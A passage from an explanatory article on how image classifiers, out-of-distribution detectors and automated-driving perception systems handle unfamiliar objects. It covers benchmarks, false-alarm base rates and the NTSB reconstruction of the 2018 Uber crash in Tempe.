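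where the two means are for distorted and undistorted pictures, and s_ud is the standard deviation of the logits for undistorted ones. Suppose people average 90% on ordinary pictures and 70% on blurred ones, and the standard deviation is 0.3 (invented numbers). The logits are 2.20 and 0.85, so the blur scores −4.5. Any other distortion with the same score is about equally hard for people, whatever it looks like.

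The scores fell into four groups, which Xu and colleagues call reference, near-OOD, far-OOD and extreme-OOD (OOD stands for "out-of-distribution"). People did no better than guessing in the extreme group. Researchers learn little from comparing errors there, so Xu and colleagues left that group out when they ranked 31 models.

The paper ranks the models by how closely their errors resembled people's, relative to how closely people's errors resembled each other's. The measure averages kappa with a second score, misclassification agreement, which measures whether two viewers give the same wrong answer on pictures that both get wrong. At moderate difficulty (near-OOD), convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers did. At high difficulty (far-OOD), transformers made the more human-like errors, and under heavy blur or noise the kappa between convolutional networks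 and people was close to zero. Vision-language models ranked high at both levels, but were only about equal to transformers on the harder pictures. The paper's introduction swaps transformers and convolutional networks by mistake, but its results, discussion and abstract agree on the order given here.

These rankings don't isolate the effect of a network's design, because the vision-language models had trained on far more pictures than most of the others, and the transformer group includes EfficientNet, a convolutional network. No model agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other, which is a firmer result than the rankings.

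Human-like errors aren't always desirable. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) compares a model's accuracy with its agreement with people, meaning how often it gives the typical human answer. Accuracy minus agreement equals the share of pictures that the model gets right and people get wrong, minus the share on which it repeats their mistake. A model that corrects human mistakes therefore becomes less human by this measure. In driving, different errors can be useful, because an attentive person and the system may each notice something that the other misreads.

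### Newer vision-language models

The vision-language models in the pose study date from 2024 or earlier, and more recent tests give only indirect evidence about unusual poses. Murlidaran and Eckstein's comparison with people includes GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, but it used everyday and social scenes. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) tests models on pictures that contradict common expectations. Asked what kind of object a picture showed, LLaVA-NeXT-8B answered correctly 19% of the time and Llama-3.2-11B 32%, though both are small models by 2026 standards. Their errors show that expectations can override what is in the picture, but the test doesn't rotate objects. Gemini's result in 2024 makes it plausible that today's leading models recognise most rotated objects, but a test with 3D models that have never been online would be stronger evidence.

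### From the laboratory to the windscreen

Laboratory tests are easier than driving in some ways. Participants knew that every picture contained an object, looked straight at it, and chose from two or 16 names. A driver has to notice the object first, perhaps while looking elsewhere or thinking about something else. The tests measured how often people mislabeled objects and left out most of what could make a driver miss one.

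The pictures were also large, spanning 3 degrees of the visual field in the 2021 study, 5 degrees in LAION-C and 13.3 degrees in the pose study. A car 1.8 metres wide spans 3 degrees from about 34 metres away and 13.3 degrees from about 8 metres. At 100 km/h, a driver covers those 34 metres in about 1.2 seconds. From 150 metres, where a driver still has time to brake gently, the same car spans only 0.7 degrees.

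In other ways the laboratory was harder than driving. A driver's view of the road isn't masked after a fraction of a second, and the driver can look again as the object grows larger and its angle changes. The road and the behaviour of other traffic also give clues that a still picture of an isolated object lacks. People in the pose study made few errors on rotated objects once they had about two seconds, so a driver who looks at an overturned truck for that long in good light will probably recognise it. The 98.9% figure does not measure how often drivers look in time, and an error rate for human drivers has to include the times when they don't.

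## Do models notice when something is unfamiliar?

A model that misnames an object does less harm if the system also flags the object as unfamiliar. An ordinary classifier has no output for unfamiliarity, so engineers add an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which scores how unfamiliar each input is. The system raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but lets more unfamiliar inputs through.

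### Four ways to compute the score

The simplest detector flags an image as unfamiliar when the classifier's confidence, its highest softmax probability, is low. It needs no extra training, but it misses unfamiliar images that the classifier labels with high confidence, which happens often when images are very different from the training data.

Softmax confidence also ignores the overall level of the class scores, so 4, 2 and 0 give the same value as −6, −8 and −10. The energy score keeps this difference:

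$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

Here z₁ to z_K are the class scores. The energy is −4.1 for the first set of scores and 5.9 for the second, and inputs with high energy count as unfamiliar.

Distance scores look inside the network. Just before the class scores, a classifier has reduced the picture to a list of several hundred or more numbers, called features. Engineers run the training pictures through the network, record the average features μ_c of each class c, and measure how the features vary around these averages (the covariance Σ). For a new picture with features φ, the squared Mahalanobis distance to class c is

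$$d_c = (\phi - \mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (\phi - \mu_c)$$

The score is the distance to the nearest class. Dividing by the covariance makes a deviation count for more in directions where training pictures vary little. A deviation of three units gives a squared distance of 9 in a direction where they typically vary by one unit, but only 1 where they vary by three. Another version stores the features of many training pictures and measures the distance to the nearest ones.

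Engineers can also train the model on pictures that belong to none of its classes, a method called outlier exposure. They train it to spread its probability evenly over the classes for these pictures. For road scenes, they often cut objects out of other photo collections and paste them into street photographs. They hope the model will also become less confident about objects that were not among the examples.

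### Measuring a detector

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a vehicle has to use a single threshold.

The false-alarm rate at 95% detection (FPR95) is the share of ordinary inputs that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs. Some papers use the same name for a different quantity. For example, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary images pass and report the share of unfamiliar images that also pass, which is the miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate.

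Results also depend on how unfamiliar the test images are. Researchers classify them as near or far OOD by how close their content is to the training categories, as *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains. For a model trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the photographs in CIFAR-10 are near OOD and handwritten digits are far OOD.

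### Results for classifiers

Lee and Kang tested 11 public ImageNet networks on two collections of near-OOD images and three of far-OOD images. The table shows AUROC in percent for five of the networks, averaged separately over the near and far collections.

| Network | Type | Softmax (near / far) | Energy (near / far) | Distance (near / far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older training | Convolutional | 76.0 / 84.6 | 75.9 / 88.8 | 72.3 / 93.4 |
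| ResNet-50, newer training | Convolutional | 72.6 / 80.8 | 54.5 / 51.2 | 80.9 / 92.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 73.5 / 85.3 | 62.4 / 78.3 | 81.3 / 93.1 |
| SwinV2-B | Transformer | 83.1 / 90.4 | 84.9 / 88.6 | 86.0 / 96.6 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | Convolutional | 85.3 / 92.2 | 86.6 / 92.9 | 91.1 / 96.8 |

The distance score, a version of the Mahalanobis distance, usually works best. It averages 87.3% across all 11 networks and five collections, compared with 82.0% for softmax and 75.8% for energy. But it does worse than softmax on near images with the older ResNet-50. Energy works fairly well with that network but does no better than guessing with the newer ResNet-50, which has the same architecture but was trained differently. A score that works on one network therefore needs to be tested again on each new network.

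Transformers have no clear advantage. The best network in the table is convolutional, and both it and SwinV2-B were pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet. Such pre-training can include the categories that a test treats as unknown, as Kuang and Wong (2026) point out for ImageNet-O in *Understanding vision transformer quantization robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection*.

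A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many unfamiliar images. At a 5% false alarm rate, ConvNeXtV2-B with the distance score misses 23% of them on average. The miss rate ranges from 1% in the easiest collection to 49% in the hardest, which is one of the near collections.

Vision-language models can also detect unfamiliar images by comparing a picture with the names of known classes and with texts that shouldn't fit any of them. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an AUROC of 84.2% on NINCO, a near collection, and 96.7% on Textures, a far one. ConvNeXtV2-B with the distance score gets 95.1% on NINCO and 92.6% on Textures, so adding language doesn't guarantee better detection.

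Detectors fitted using unfamiliar images can look better than they are when they are tested on images from the same collections. Lee and Kang fitted various detectors to the features of trained networks, using some unfamiliar (OOD) images. With the ImageNet networks, a simple linear detector reached an AUROC of 98.9% on new images from a collection used for fitting, but 91.7% on a collection it had not seen. A distance-based score that used no OOD images reached 89.1% on the unseen collection. With networks trained on CIFAR-100, the linear detector fell from 94.5% to 74.7%, below the distance-based score's 80.8%. The detectors had mostly learned to recognise particular collections. Choosing one constant on a separate validation collection did not inflate the results in this way.

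These experiments didn't retrain the networks themselves, so they don't measure outlier exposure directly. But they show why a good result on one set of outliers is weak evidence of a good result on another. This matters for driving because a vehicle will encounter objects that nobody chose as examples.

Compressing a network to fit a small computer can also make it worse at detecting unfamiliar images. Kuang and Wong reduced the numbers in small vision transformers from 32 bits to 4 and tested how well the softmax score detected such images. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a detector ranks unfamiliar images above ordinary ones, fell by 9.5 and 12.0 points for two networks trained only on ImageNet, and by 15.0 and 19.2 points for their counterparts pre-trained on the larger version of ImageNet.

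### Unknown objects in road scenes

In anomaly segmentation, a model marks the pixels that belong to an unknown object in a mostly familiar street photograph. Most models tested on this learn the 19 standard classes of Cityscapes, so a cow or a cardboard box counts as unknown.

Fishyscapes, one of the main benchmarks, has two parts. Its Static part contains Cityscapes photographs with objects pasted into them, while its Lost and Found part contains photographs of real objects that people placed on roads. SegmentMeIfYouCan has two tracks. The anomaly track contains web photographs of animals and other unusual things, which can be any size and anywhere in the picture. The obstacle track shows mostly small objects placed on the road, some photographed at night or in bad weather.

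The usual score is average precision (AP). Precision is the share of marked pixels that belong to an unknown object, and AP averages it over all levels of detection. The table lists the highest AP values in several recent papers.

| Benchmark | What it counts | AP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static | Pixels | 98.0 |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | Pixels | 93.6 |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | Pixels | 96.6 |
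| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | Pixels | 96.9 |
| OoDIS | Whole objects | 25.2 |
| DriveOSS | 3D points | 12.6 |

The figures for Static and the anomaly track are the developers' own results for *LARAD* (2026), a method built on a large vision transformer. LARAD scored 77.8% on Lost and Found, compared with 93.6% for a rival method, PixOOD. The obstacle figure comes from a comparison on validation pictures in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026). In the same comparison, plain softmax confidence had an AP of 6.0% on Lost and Found, so the specialised methods do much better.

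Scores that count pixels give more weight to large objects. If a picture contains a cow of 100,000 pixels and a tyre of 500, a method that finds only the cow has found 99.5% of the object pixels but half of the objects. *OoDIS* (Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) therefore relabelled the Lost and Found and SegmentMeIfYouCan pictures object by object. UGainS, the best of three methods, had an average precision of 25.2% for outlining objects and 11.1% for drawing boxes around them. Its outlining score was 8.5% for objects smaller than 1,000 pixels and 34.4% for medium-sized ones. Objects that look small are often distant, and a vehicle needs to detect them early.

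Nekrasov and colleagues conclude that even UGainS missed most of the objects in the box task. Its average recall was 41%, but this measure also requires a close fit, so some objects counted as missed had a box that was too loose. These are the benchmark's first results, and newer methods may do better. Nekrasov and colleagues already mention that text-guided detectors did clearly better than conventional ones.

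### DriveOSS and 3D points

Lidar measures the shape of any object, known or not, which might help a model notice unfamiliar ones. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12,661 frames from a car with a lidar and six cameras, recorded in clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather and at night. The unknown objects include ladders, office chairs, shopping carts and fallen signs. The team placed some on or beside the road and came across others while driving. A model has to score how unfamiliar each lidar point is.

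A method called LIDO had the best AUROC, 91.7%, but to catch 95% of the points on unknown objects, it also had to flag 32.7% of the ordinary points (its FPR95). Another method had the highest AP, 12.6%, but an FPR95 of 100%. It ranked some unknown points fairly well but gave others such low scores that it had to flag every point to catch 95% of the unknown ones. Adding camera images to the lidar improved the recognition of known objects in ordinary scenes but did not consistently help find unknown ones.

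Trying to flag unknown objects can also make a model worse at labelling known ones. In the test scenes, LIDO's average overlap with the correct labels for the 19 known classes was 41.0%. This fell to 23.0% when LIDO relabelled suspicious points as unknown, because many of those points belonged to things it had already labelled correctly.

### Bad images and unlabelled pixels

Detectors also have to work when the image is poor. In 2024, researchers tested current detection methods on driving images affected by bad weather, motion blur, dirty lenses and damaged image sensors, and found weaknesses in all the methods. Even changing single pixels, as an ageing sensor might, could noticeably change the results. Part of the difficulty is deciding what a detector should flag. Heavy rain may itself be unfamiliar to the model, but a detector that flags the whole wet street doesn't help find a ladder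 on it.

Another use of an unfamiliarity score is to leave suspicious pixels unlabelled. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, tried this with three convolutional networks trained on Cityscapes. They removed pixels whose outputs lay far from those of correctly labelled training pixels, then measured the risk on the rest. They set a limit of 15% on this risk, defined as one minus the overlap between predicted and correct labels.

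While staying within the limit, the networks could label more than 98% of the pixels in new Cityscapes pictures, but less than 1% in pictures from the United States. Even the best network had a risk of 28.6% when it labelled half of the pixels in the US pictures. In pictures from Karlsruhe, Germany, two of the networks could label 86% and 93% of the pixels within the limit, and the third could label 46%.

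Some of these losses come from differences in cameras and labelling rules rather than from unfamiliar streets. But the figures also show the method at its best, because the researchers tried 60 thresholds on every picture, which they say a vehicle couldn't do while driving. In some tests, stricter thresholds raised the risk because they removed more correct pixels than wrong ones. The vehicle also still has to decide how to drive around whatever is in the unlabelled pixels.

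### Why most alarms are false

All these rates leave out how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose that 1 frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and that a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar frames with 5% false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.0001}{0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.05 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0019$$

or about 1 in 527. At ten frames per second, 10,000 frames take less than 17 minutes. In that time the detector raises about 500 false alarms, or one every two seconds. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01%.

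The rate of 1 unfamiliar image in 10,000 is an assumption, but the 95% detection rate is generous. ConvNeXtV2-B with the distance score caught 77% of unfamiliar images while raising false alarms on 5% of familiar ones. At the assumed rate, about 1 in 650 of its alarms would be real.

Lidar tests show the same problem with measured base rates. *ReinSeg* (2026) uses 1,960 scans from STU, a dataset recorded to include unknown objects, but only 87,499 of the roughly 194 million points, or 1 in 2,216, belong to such objects. A detector that caught 95% of those points and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would flag about 42 unknown-object points and 4,900 ordinary ones per scan. On DriveOSS, the points LIDO flagged overlapped the unknown objects by only 1.07%, at a threshold meant to catch 95% of the unknown points. Unless LIDO missed nearly all of those points, only about 1 in 90 of the points it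 flagged belonged to an unknown object.

Combining frames could greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose the system raises an alarm only if at least eight of ten successive frames exceed the threshold. If errors were independent from frame to frame, it would still catch 98.8% of objects that stayed in view, and false alarms would practically disappear. But a strange shadow or a reflective sign also stays in view, so it can cause the same error in successive frames. If every false alarm lasted for all ten frames, combining frames would not help, and still only 1 alarm in 527 would be real.

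Some false alarms probably flicker between frames while others persist. If four fifths flickered and the rest persisted, combining frames would cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 1%, and roughly 1 alarm in 106 would be real. The four-fifths figure is invented, because benchmarks such as DriveOSS score single frames, and Yan and colleagues leave the use of successive frames to future work. Combining frames also delays the alarm. Ten frames take about a second, in which a car at 100 km/h covers 28 metres.

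A system can also limit alarms to the road surface. Yan and Elger's method outlines the road, finds areas inside the outline that the segmentation model did not label as road, and uses CLIP to check whether each one contains a known object, such as a car. On the Lost and Found part of Fishyscapes, with detection held at 95%, this cut the share of ordinary pixels wrongly flagged from 35.7% to 11.2%. If unfamiliar objects are equally common in both cases, that means about a third as many false alarms for every correct one. On RoadAnomaly, another set of photographs of unusual objects, the false-alarm rate stayed at 28.9%.

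The benefit of limiting alarms to the road depends on where a detector's false alarms occur, which some benchmarks can't measure. The obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan ignores everything outside the drivable area, so a false alarm on a building doesn't affect the score. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) therefore also scores whole frames from the original Lost and Found dataset. Limiting alarms to the road also has a drawback, since the system would ignore a deer on the verge until it stepped onto the road.

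If four fifths of the false alarms came from outside the road, excluding them would raise the share of real alarms from 1 in 527 to about 1 in 106. If combining frames then removed four fifths of the remaining false alarms, about 1 alarm in 22 would be real. The false alarms left over would come from things on the road that stay in view, such as a puddle or a patch of new asphalt, which the system would have to recognise in order to dismiss.

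## What does a driving system do with an object it was not trained on?

A vehicle can avoid an obstacle if some part of its software detects something solid in the way and the later parts act on that information. It doesn't have to recognise the obstacle, or even flag it as unfamiliar.

### From the sensors to the brakes

Suppose a mattress is lying in a motorway lane. Cameras record its colour and outline, lidar measures the distance to points on its surface, and radar may pick up a weak echo. The sensors work the same way for a mattress as for a car, so the mattress's unfamiliarity starts to matter only when software interprets the signals.

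A detector with a fixed list of classes learns during training to treat unlabelled objects as background and not to draw boxes around them. It may therefore ignore a mattress in the road, but it may also draw a box around it and classify it as a car.

Many systems also look for obstacles without classifying them. Software can group lidar points above the road surface into clusters, or divide the space around the vehicle into cells and estimate which ones are occupied. These methods can detect the mattress even though no label fits it.

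Fusion software combines these results, and a tracker links them over time to estimate how each object is moving. The system then predicts where each object will go and plans a path around it. The system can lose the mattress at any of these steps.

| Step | How the system can lose or misjudge the mattress | What may recover it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | It is dark, far away or too flat to reflect many laser pulses | Another sensor, or the same one at closer range |
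| Detector with a fixed list | The detector treats it as background or gives it a wrong label | A class-free obstacle map |
| Class-free obstacle map | The software removes it along with the road surface | A camera detector that has a suitable class |
| Fusion | The rules discard an object that only one sensor reports | A rule that accepts one strong report |
| Tracking | The track breaks when detections flicker or the label changes | A track that survives such changes |
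| Prediction and planning | The planner treats it as something harmless, like a plastic bag | An estimate of how bad a collision would be |

Not every system has these separate steps. *Semantic-Drive* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) mentions systems such as Waymo's EMMA, in which a single model can turn sensor data into driving commands. It is harder to tell where such a system lost an object.

### CODA and detectors with a fixed list

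In *CODA*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested the camera detector by itself. They took 1,500 scenes from three driving datasets recorded in Germany, Singapore and China, and labelled 5,937 objects that could block the car's path and were likely to be missed by common detectors. More than 90% of the objects belong to classes outside the usual list, such as dogs and strollers. However, most are traffic cones, barriers and similar equipment, which are less unusual than the collection's purpose suggests.

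The researchers ran detectors that had trained on ordinary driving pictures. The best one reached a mean average recall of 12.8%. Recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector finds. An object counts as found if a reported box overlaps the true box by at least a threshold t, measured as intersection over union. Average recall repeats the count at ten thresholds and takes the mean:

$$\text{AR} = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{t \,\in\, \{0.50,\, 0.55,\, \ldots,\, 0.95\}} \text{recall}(t)$$

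A box with an overlap of 0.72 passes five of the ten thresholds, so its object counts as half found. In this test, a box counted regardless of its label.

At the single threshold of 0.5, the same detector, a RetinaNet trained on the BDD100K dataset, found 23.2% of the objects, so the 12.8% doesn't mean that it overlooked 87% of them. The best detector found 25.2%, so every detector failed to box about three quarters of the objects or more. On ordinary pictures from BDD100K, RetinaNet had an average recall of 40.4%.

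Part of the drop comes from how the test was made. Some of the detectors could recognize only six classes, such as cars and pedestrians, and had learned in training to ignore traffic cones. On unusual examples of common classes, the best detector found 63.0% of the objects at the 0.5 threshold. For most of the scenes, Li and colleagues also removed objects that another detector had found, much as ImageNet-A includes only pictures that a classifier got wrong. RetinaNet scored 10.2% on those scenes.

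In another way the measure is lenient, because recall does not account for false detections. A RetinaNet detector trained on the SODA10M dataset scored 11.9%, compared with 8.3% for Cascade R-CNN, but it drew 86 boxes per picture while Cascade R-CNN drew 21. When each was limited to ten boxes, RetinaNet scored 5.4% and Cascade R-CNN 5.5%.

These results are for detectors from 2022 or earlier with short class lists. An early "open-world" detector, which can report an object as unknown, did little better, at 8.3%. Two later systems, UNCOVER and VOLA, were tested on other collections, so their scores can't be compared with the 12.8%.

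### Finding objects without naming them

Li and colleagues started with lidar instead of a detector to find candidate objects for their collection. Their software deletes the points at ground level and groups the rest into clusters. To judge whether two neighbouring points lie on the same object, it measures the angle between the line joining them and the longer of the two laser beams. A large angle usually means a single object, while a small one means that one point lies well behind the other. The software then projects each cluster onto the camera image as a box, and discards boxes that fall mostly on background, such as buildings or road, and boxes around objects that a camera detector already recognises.

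In the 309 scenes that people had chosen without using the lidar method, it found 63.9% of the large objects and 39.6% of the medium-sized ones, with a loose overlap threshold of 0.3. Faster R-CNN, a standard camera detector, found 28.8% and 26.4%. The lidar method was designed to collect pictures, not to run in a car, but its results show that distance measurements can reveal objects that a camera detector misses.

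The method can also miss objects. It deletes ground-level points to filter out tin cans and small branches, but this could also remove a flat plank. The software drops clusters that are very small or far away. It also uses a camera model to identify the background, so if that model labels a cardboard box "road", the system can discard the box even though the lidar detected it.

A camera detector can also learn a more general sense of what an object is. In *UNCOVER* (Schmarje, Sakmann and colleagues, 2024), a team from Bosch and Kiel University added an "unknown" class to a fast detector and trained it on street scenes mixed with pictures of many other things. They also trained it to predict an occupancy score for each box, meaning the share of the box that labelled objects cover:

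$$\text{occupancy} = \frac{\text{area of the box covered by any labelled objects}}{\text{area of the box}}$$

Suppose a box has an area of 100 and covers 40 units of one car and 30 of another, with no overlap between the cars. Its occupancy is 0.7. If the cars have areas of 60 and 50, the box's intersection over union with either is at most a third, so it would score poorly on the usual measure. The occupancy score rewards the model for detecting that something is there even when it can't locate the boundary between objects. At run time, the system keeps high-occupancy boxes that it would otherwise have discarded and reports them as unknown.

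Schmarje and colleagues report that their method had up to 25% higher recall of unknown objects than YoloWorld, a detector that searches for objects by text description. More sensitive detectors also tend to pick up shadows and road markings, so the team added a filter that uses depth. An upright object is at nearly the same distance from top to bottom, while a flat road surface gets steadily farther away. On average, the filter cut the false positive rate by 18.4%. It filters only detections near the vehicle, where depth estimates are precise enough.

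### Searching by text

Open-vocabulary detectors such as YoloWorld look for objects that engineers describe in words, instead of a fixed list of categories. Engineers can ask for "orange drum" or "debris" without first collecting labelled pictures of them. But they still have to choose the words, and the detector can fail to report an object that fits none of them.

Guillen-Perez used such a detector to search recorded drives for rare scenes, with search terms such as "jersey barrier" and "puddle". The detector kept anything with a confidence above 0.15, a threshold that lets in many false detections. Vision-language models then checked each detection against the image, for example to reject a "person" that was only a poster. Another model compared their outputs and resolved any conflicts. On scenes from the nuScenes dataset, the system had a recall of 96.6%, compared with 47.5% for a search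 with CLIP.

This design avoids discarding real objects that the detector is unsure about. In one construction scene, the detector gave a distant traffic cone a confidence of only 0.45, and a stricter threshold would have removed it. But the system runs on recordings, where several large models have time to examine each frame, and it is mainly used to find rare objects for the next training set. Its recall figure therefore doesn't show what share of these objects a moving car would detect.

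### Describing how to treat an object

The planner needs more than an object's correct name to decide what to do. If the perception software reports a mattress, the planner must still determine whether the vehicle can drive over it and how bad a collision would be. Engineers could write down these answers for individual kinds of objects, but the list would never be complete.

In *VOLA*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a model to predict these properties directly. The model gives each pixel a drivability rank from 0 (no place to drive) to 6 (the vehicle's own lane) and a vulnerability rank from 0 (nothing to hit) to 4 (an unprotected person or animal). On the vulnerability scale, cars and trucks rank 3, walls 2 and light obstacles 1.

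The model uses the internal representation that Qwen3.5, a vision-language model, forms before producing any text. Each cell of this representation covers 32 by 32 pixels, and a small network sharpens the result to full resolution. The team trained the model on 3,752 frames from a driving simulator and tested it on objects that weren't in those frames, including real animals and lost cargo in photographs.

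On the real photographs, VOLA gave the correct vulnerability rank to 69.4% of the pixels on unusual objects, averaged over the ranks. The best of four ordinary segmentation models trained on the same labels reached 57.1%. VOLA got 77.5% of the pixels right for people and animals but only 38.3% for light obstacles. On familiar objects, it did about as well as the ordinary models.

All the models trained on these labels marked at least 97.8% of the pixels on unusual objects in the photographs as non-drivable. This is encouraging, since avoiding an area matters more than ranking it, but the test counts only those pixels, so a model that marked the entire road as non-drivable would score 100%.

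Existing vision-language systems did much worse when asked for the same maps. LISA, the best of them on the photographs, marked 69.4% of the unusual pixels as non-drivable, and CorrCLIP marked 1.4%. A general model may recognize a cow and still fail to produce a usable map of where not to drive. Zhang and colleagues have not yet connected VOLA to a planner, so nobody knows how much its maps would improve driving.

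### Hazards outside the task

A model may also omit a hazard it is able to report because its instructions ask about something else. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) tested this with 36 written driving scenarios. Each described a vehicle ahead and another hazard, such as a child entering the road. Four language models received each scenario with three different instructions.

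The extra hazard appeared in nearly all of the models' answers when the prompt was to report all hazards. It appeared in 58% to 97% of answers, depending on the model, when the prompt was to "report the lead vehicle's status", and in 8% to 33% when the prompt was to report only the lead vehicle and mention nothing else.

The last result is partly explained by the models following their instructions. The middle result is more worrying for a driving system, because the request was ordinary and didn't forbid other information. The effect was stronger in medical scenarios. When asked for a detailed work-up of a lung nodule, the same four models mentioned a second, life-threatening finding in only 8% to 53% of cases.

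The driving scenarios were text, so they tested what models report, not what they can detect in images. Shin also ran a test with pictures, but these were chest images. When asked to count ribs, GPT-4o never mentioned a yellow star pasted onto the lung, although it reported the star 96% of the time when asked to describe everything. The study has a single author, and language models judged the answers.

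Among newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro left out nearly all the extra medical findings under narrow instructions, while Claude Opus 4.8 reported 83% to 96% of them. In 24 medical scenarios, Shin also gave another model the narrow report and the original description and asked it to look for omissions. That model caught every omission but raised false alerts in 12% of matched cases that had no extra finding. A driving system could run a similar open-ended check alongside its narrower tasks, though the check would have to be fast enough to be useful.

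### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle's sensors had detected her. The *Vehicle Automation Report* from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructs, step by step, what the software did with the sensor data.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
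|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternated between vehicle and other | Alternated between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Standing still, partly in the car's path |

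The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal based on its label. It assumed a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as stationary.

Whenever the software changed its label for the woman, it stopped using her earlier positions. It then had no record of how she had been moving, so it predicted that she would stay put. When a label lasted long enough for a new track to form, the software predicted that she would move along the left lane, because vehicles and bicycles usually do. Until the last 1.5 seconds, none of these predictions put her in the car's path.

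Her earlier positions would have been informative because she was moving across the road. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, a person covers almost 6 metres, more than the width of a lane, in the 4.1 seconds between the first detection and the last row of the table.

The car also had enough time to stop when the system labelled her a bicycle, 2.5 seconds before impact. It was about 50 metres away, travelling at 45 mph (20 metres per second). Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and let it build up by no more than 5 m/s² each second, so the car needed about 42 metres to stop. Smart Cities Dive, a news site, reports that the system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, the car was only about 24 metres away.

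Even then, the software was designed to hold back its planned braking for one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If maximum braking could no longer prevent the collision, the system sounded a warning and slowed the car gradually instead of braking as hard as it could.

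Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told investigators its revised software would have identified the woman correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is the company's own claim, but it fits the timeline, since the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact.

The misperception was only one cause. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. It also criticises Uber's safety practices. Uber had switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them.

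In the Tempe crash, the wrong labels were dangerous because the system used them to predict where the pedestrian would go. This limits the argument Schmarje and colleagues make for concentrating on missed objects. They argue that overlooking an unknown object is more dangerous than calling it a road user, because calling it a road user may lead to much the same plan as naming it correctly. That is plausible for a stationary obstacle directly ahead, but less so for something whose movement the system has to predict.

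### From one camera to a whole vehicle

A test like CODA shows that a particular camera detector alone doesn't reliably find unusual objects. The effect on a vehicle with several sensors depends on what the other sensors detect and how the system combines the results.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the camera system misses 40% of unusual objects, the lidar system misses 10%, and the vehicle responds to any object that either one reports. If their misses are independent, the vehicle misses 4%. If the camera system misses everything that the lidar system misses, perhaps because those objects are all small and dark, the vehicle misses 10%, which is the most it can miss because it responds to everything the lidar system reports.

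If the vehicle responds only when both systems agree, it misses 46% with independent errors, which is worse than the camera alone. Engineers may still want some agreement to reduce false detections. If each system independently reports a phantom object in 1% of frames, a vehicle that responds to either system will respond to phantoms in about 2% of frames, compared with 0.01% if it requires both. Uber also added its one-second delay out of concern about false alarms.

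Single-picture tests also don't show how a system performs over time. A detector that misses a mattress at 100 metres may find it at 50, which can be early enough at city speeds but too late on a motorway. A system can also detect an object in frame after frame and still fail, as Uber's did, because the software doesn't connect the detections properly. Only a test that runs the whole system on continuous sensor data can reveal this kind of failure.

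In the DriveOSS lidar tests, adding camera images did not consistently help models find unknown objects. Errors also occur away from rare objects. In *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Bogdoll (2025) looked for failures by comparing two models that had learned the same task in different ways. On real driving data, most of the failures this method found occurred in situations that seemed normal.

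## How often do cars meet unfamiliar objects and scenes?

Road agencies count crashes and dataset builders count pictures or clips, so anyone estimating the exposure rate, the number of unusual encounters per mile, has to infer it from other figures.

### Unfamiliar by which definition?

*SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026), a collection of driving images from Mercedes-Benz and Esslingen University, defines rarity by how seldom something appears in driving data. A dog on a lead counts as rare because few driving images contain one, although people see them every day. The 90 rare classes also include wheelchairs, people on crutches and traffic cones, few of which would surprise a driver. Others, such as statues of cows and elephants, might surprise a driver but seldom matter for safety. Companies that collect difficult driving situations often include a car that cuts in sharply,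 even though it looks like any other car.

An exposure rate means little without a definition of what counts as an encounter. For example, in 10,000 miles a vehicle might meet 40 dogs on the pavement, two cow statues, ten cars that cut in dangerously and one mattress in its lane (all invented numbers). Counting objects that are rare in the training data gives 43 encounters, or one every 230 miles. Counting only things that look strange to a person gives three. Counting only events that are both uncommon and relevant to safety gives 11, of which one involves an unfamiliar object.

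### Shares of recorded driving

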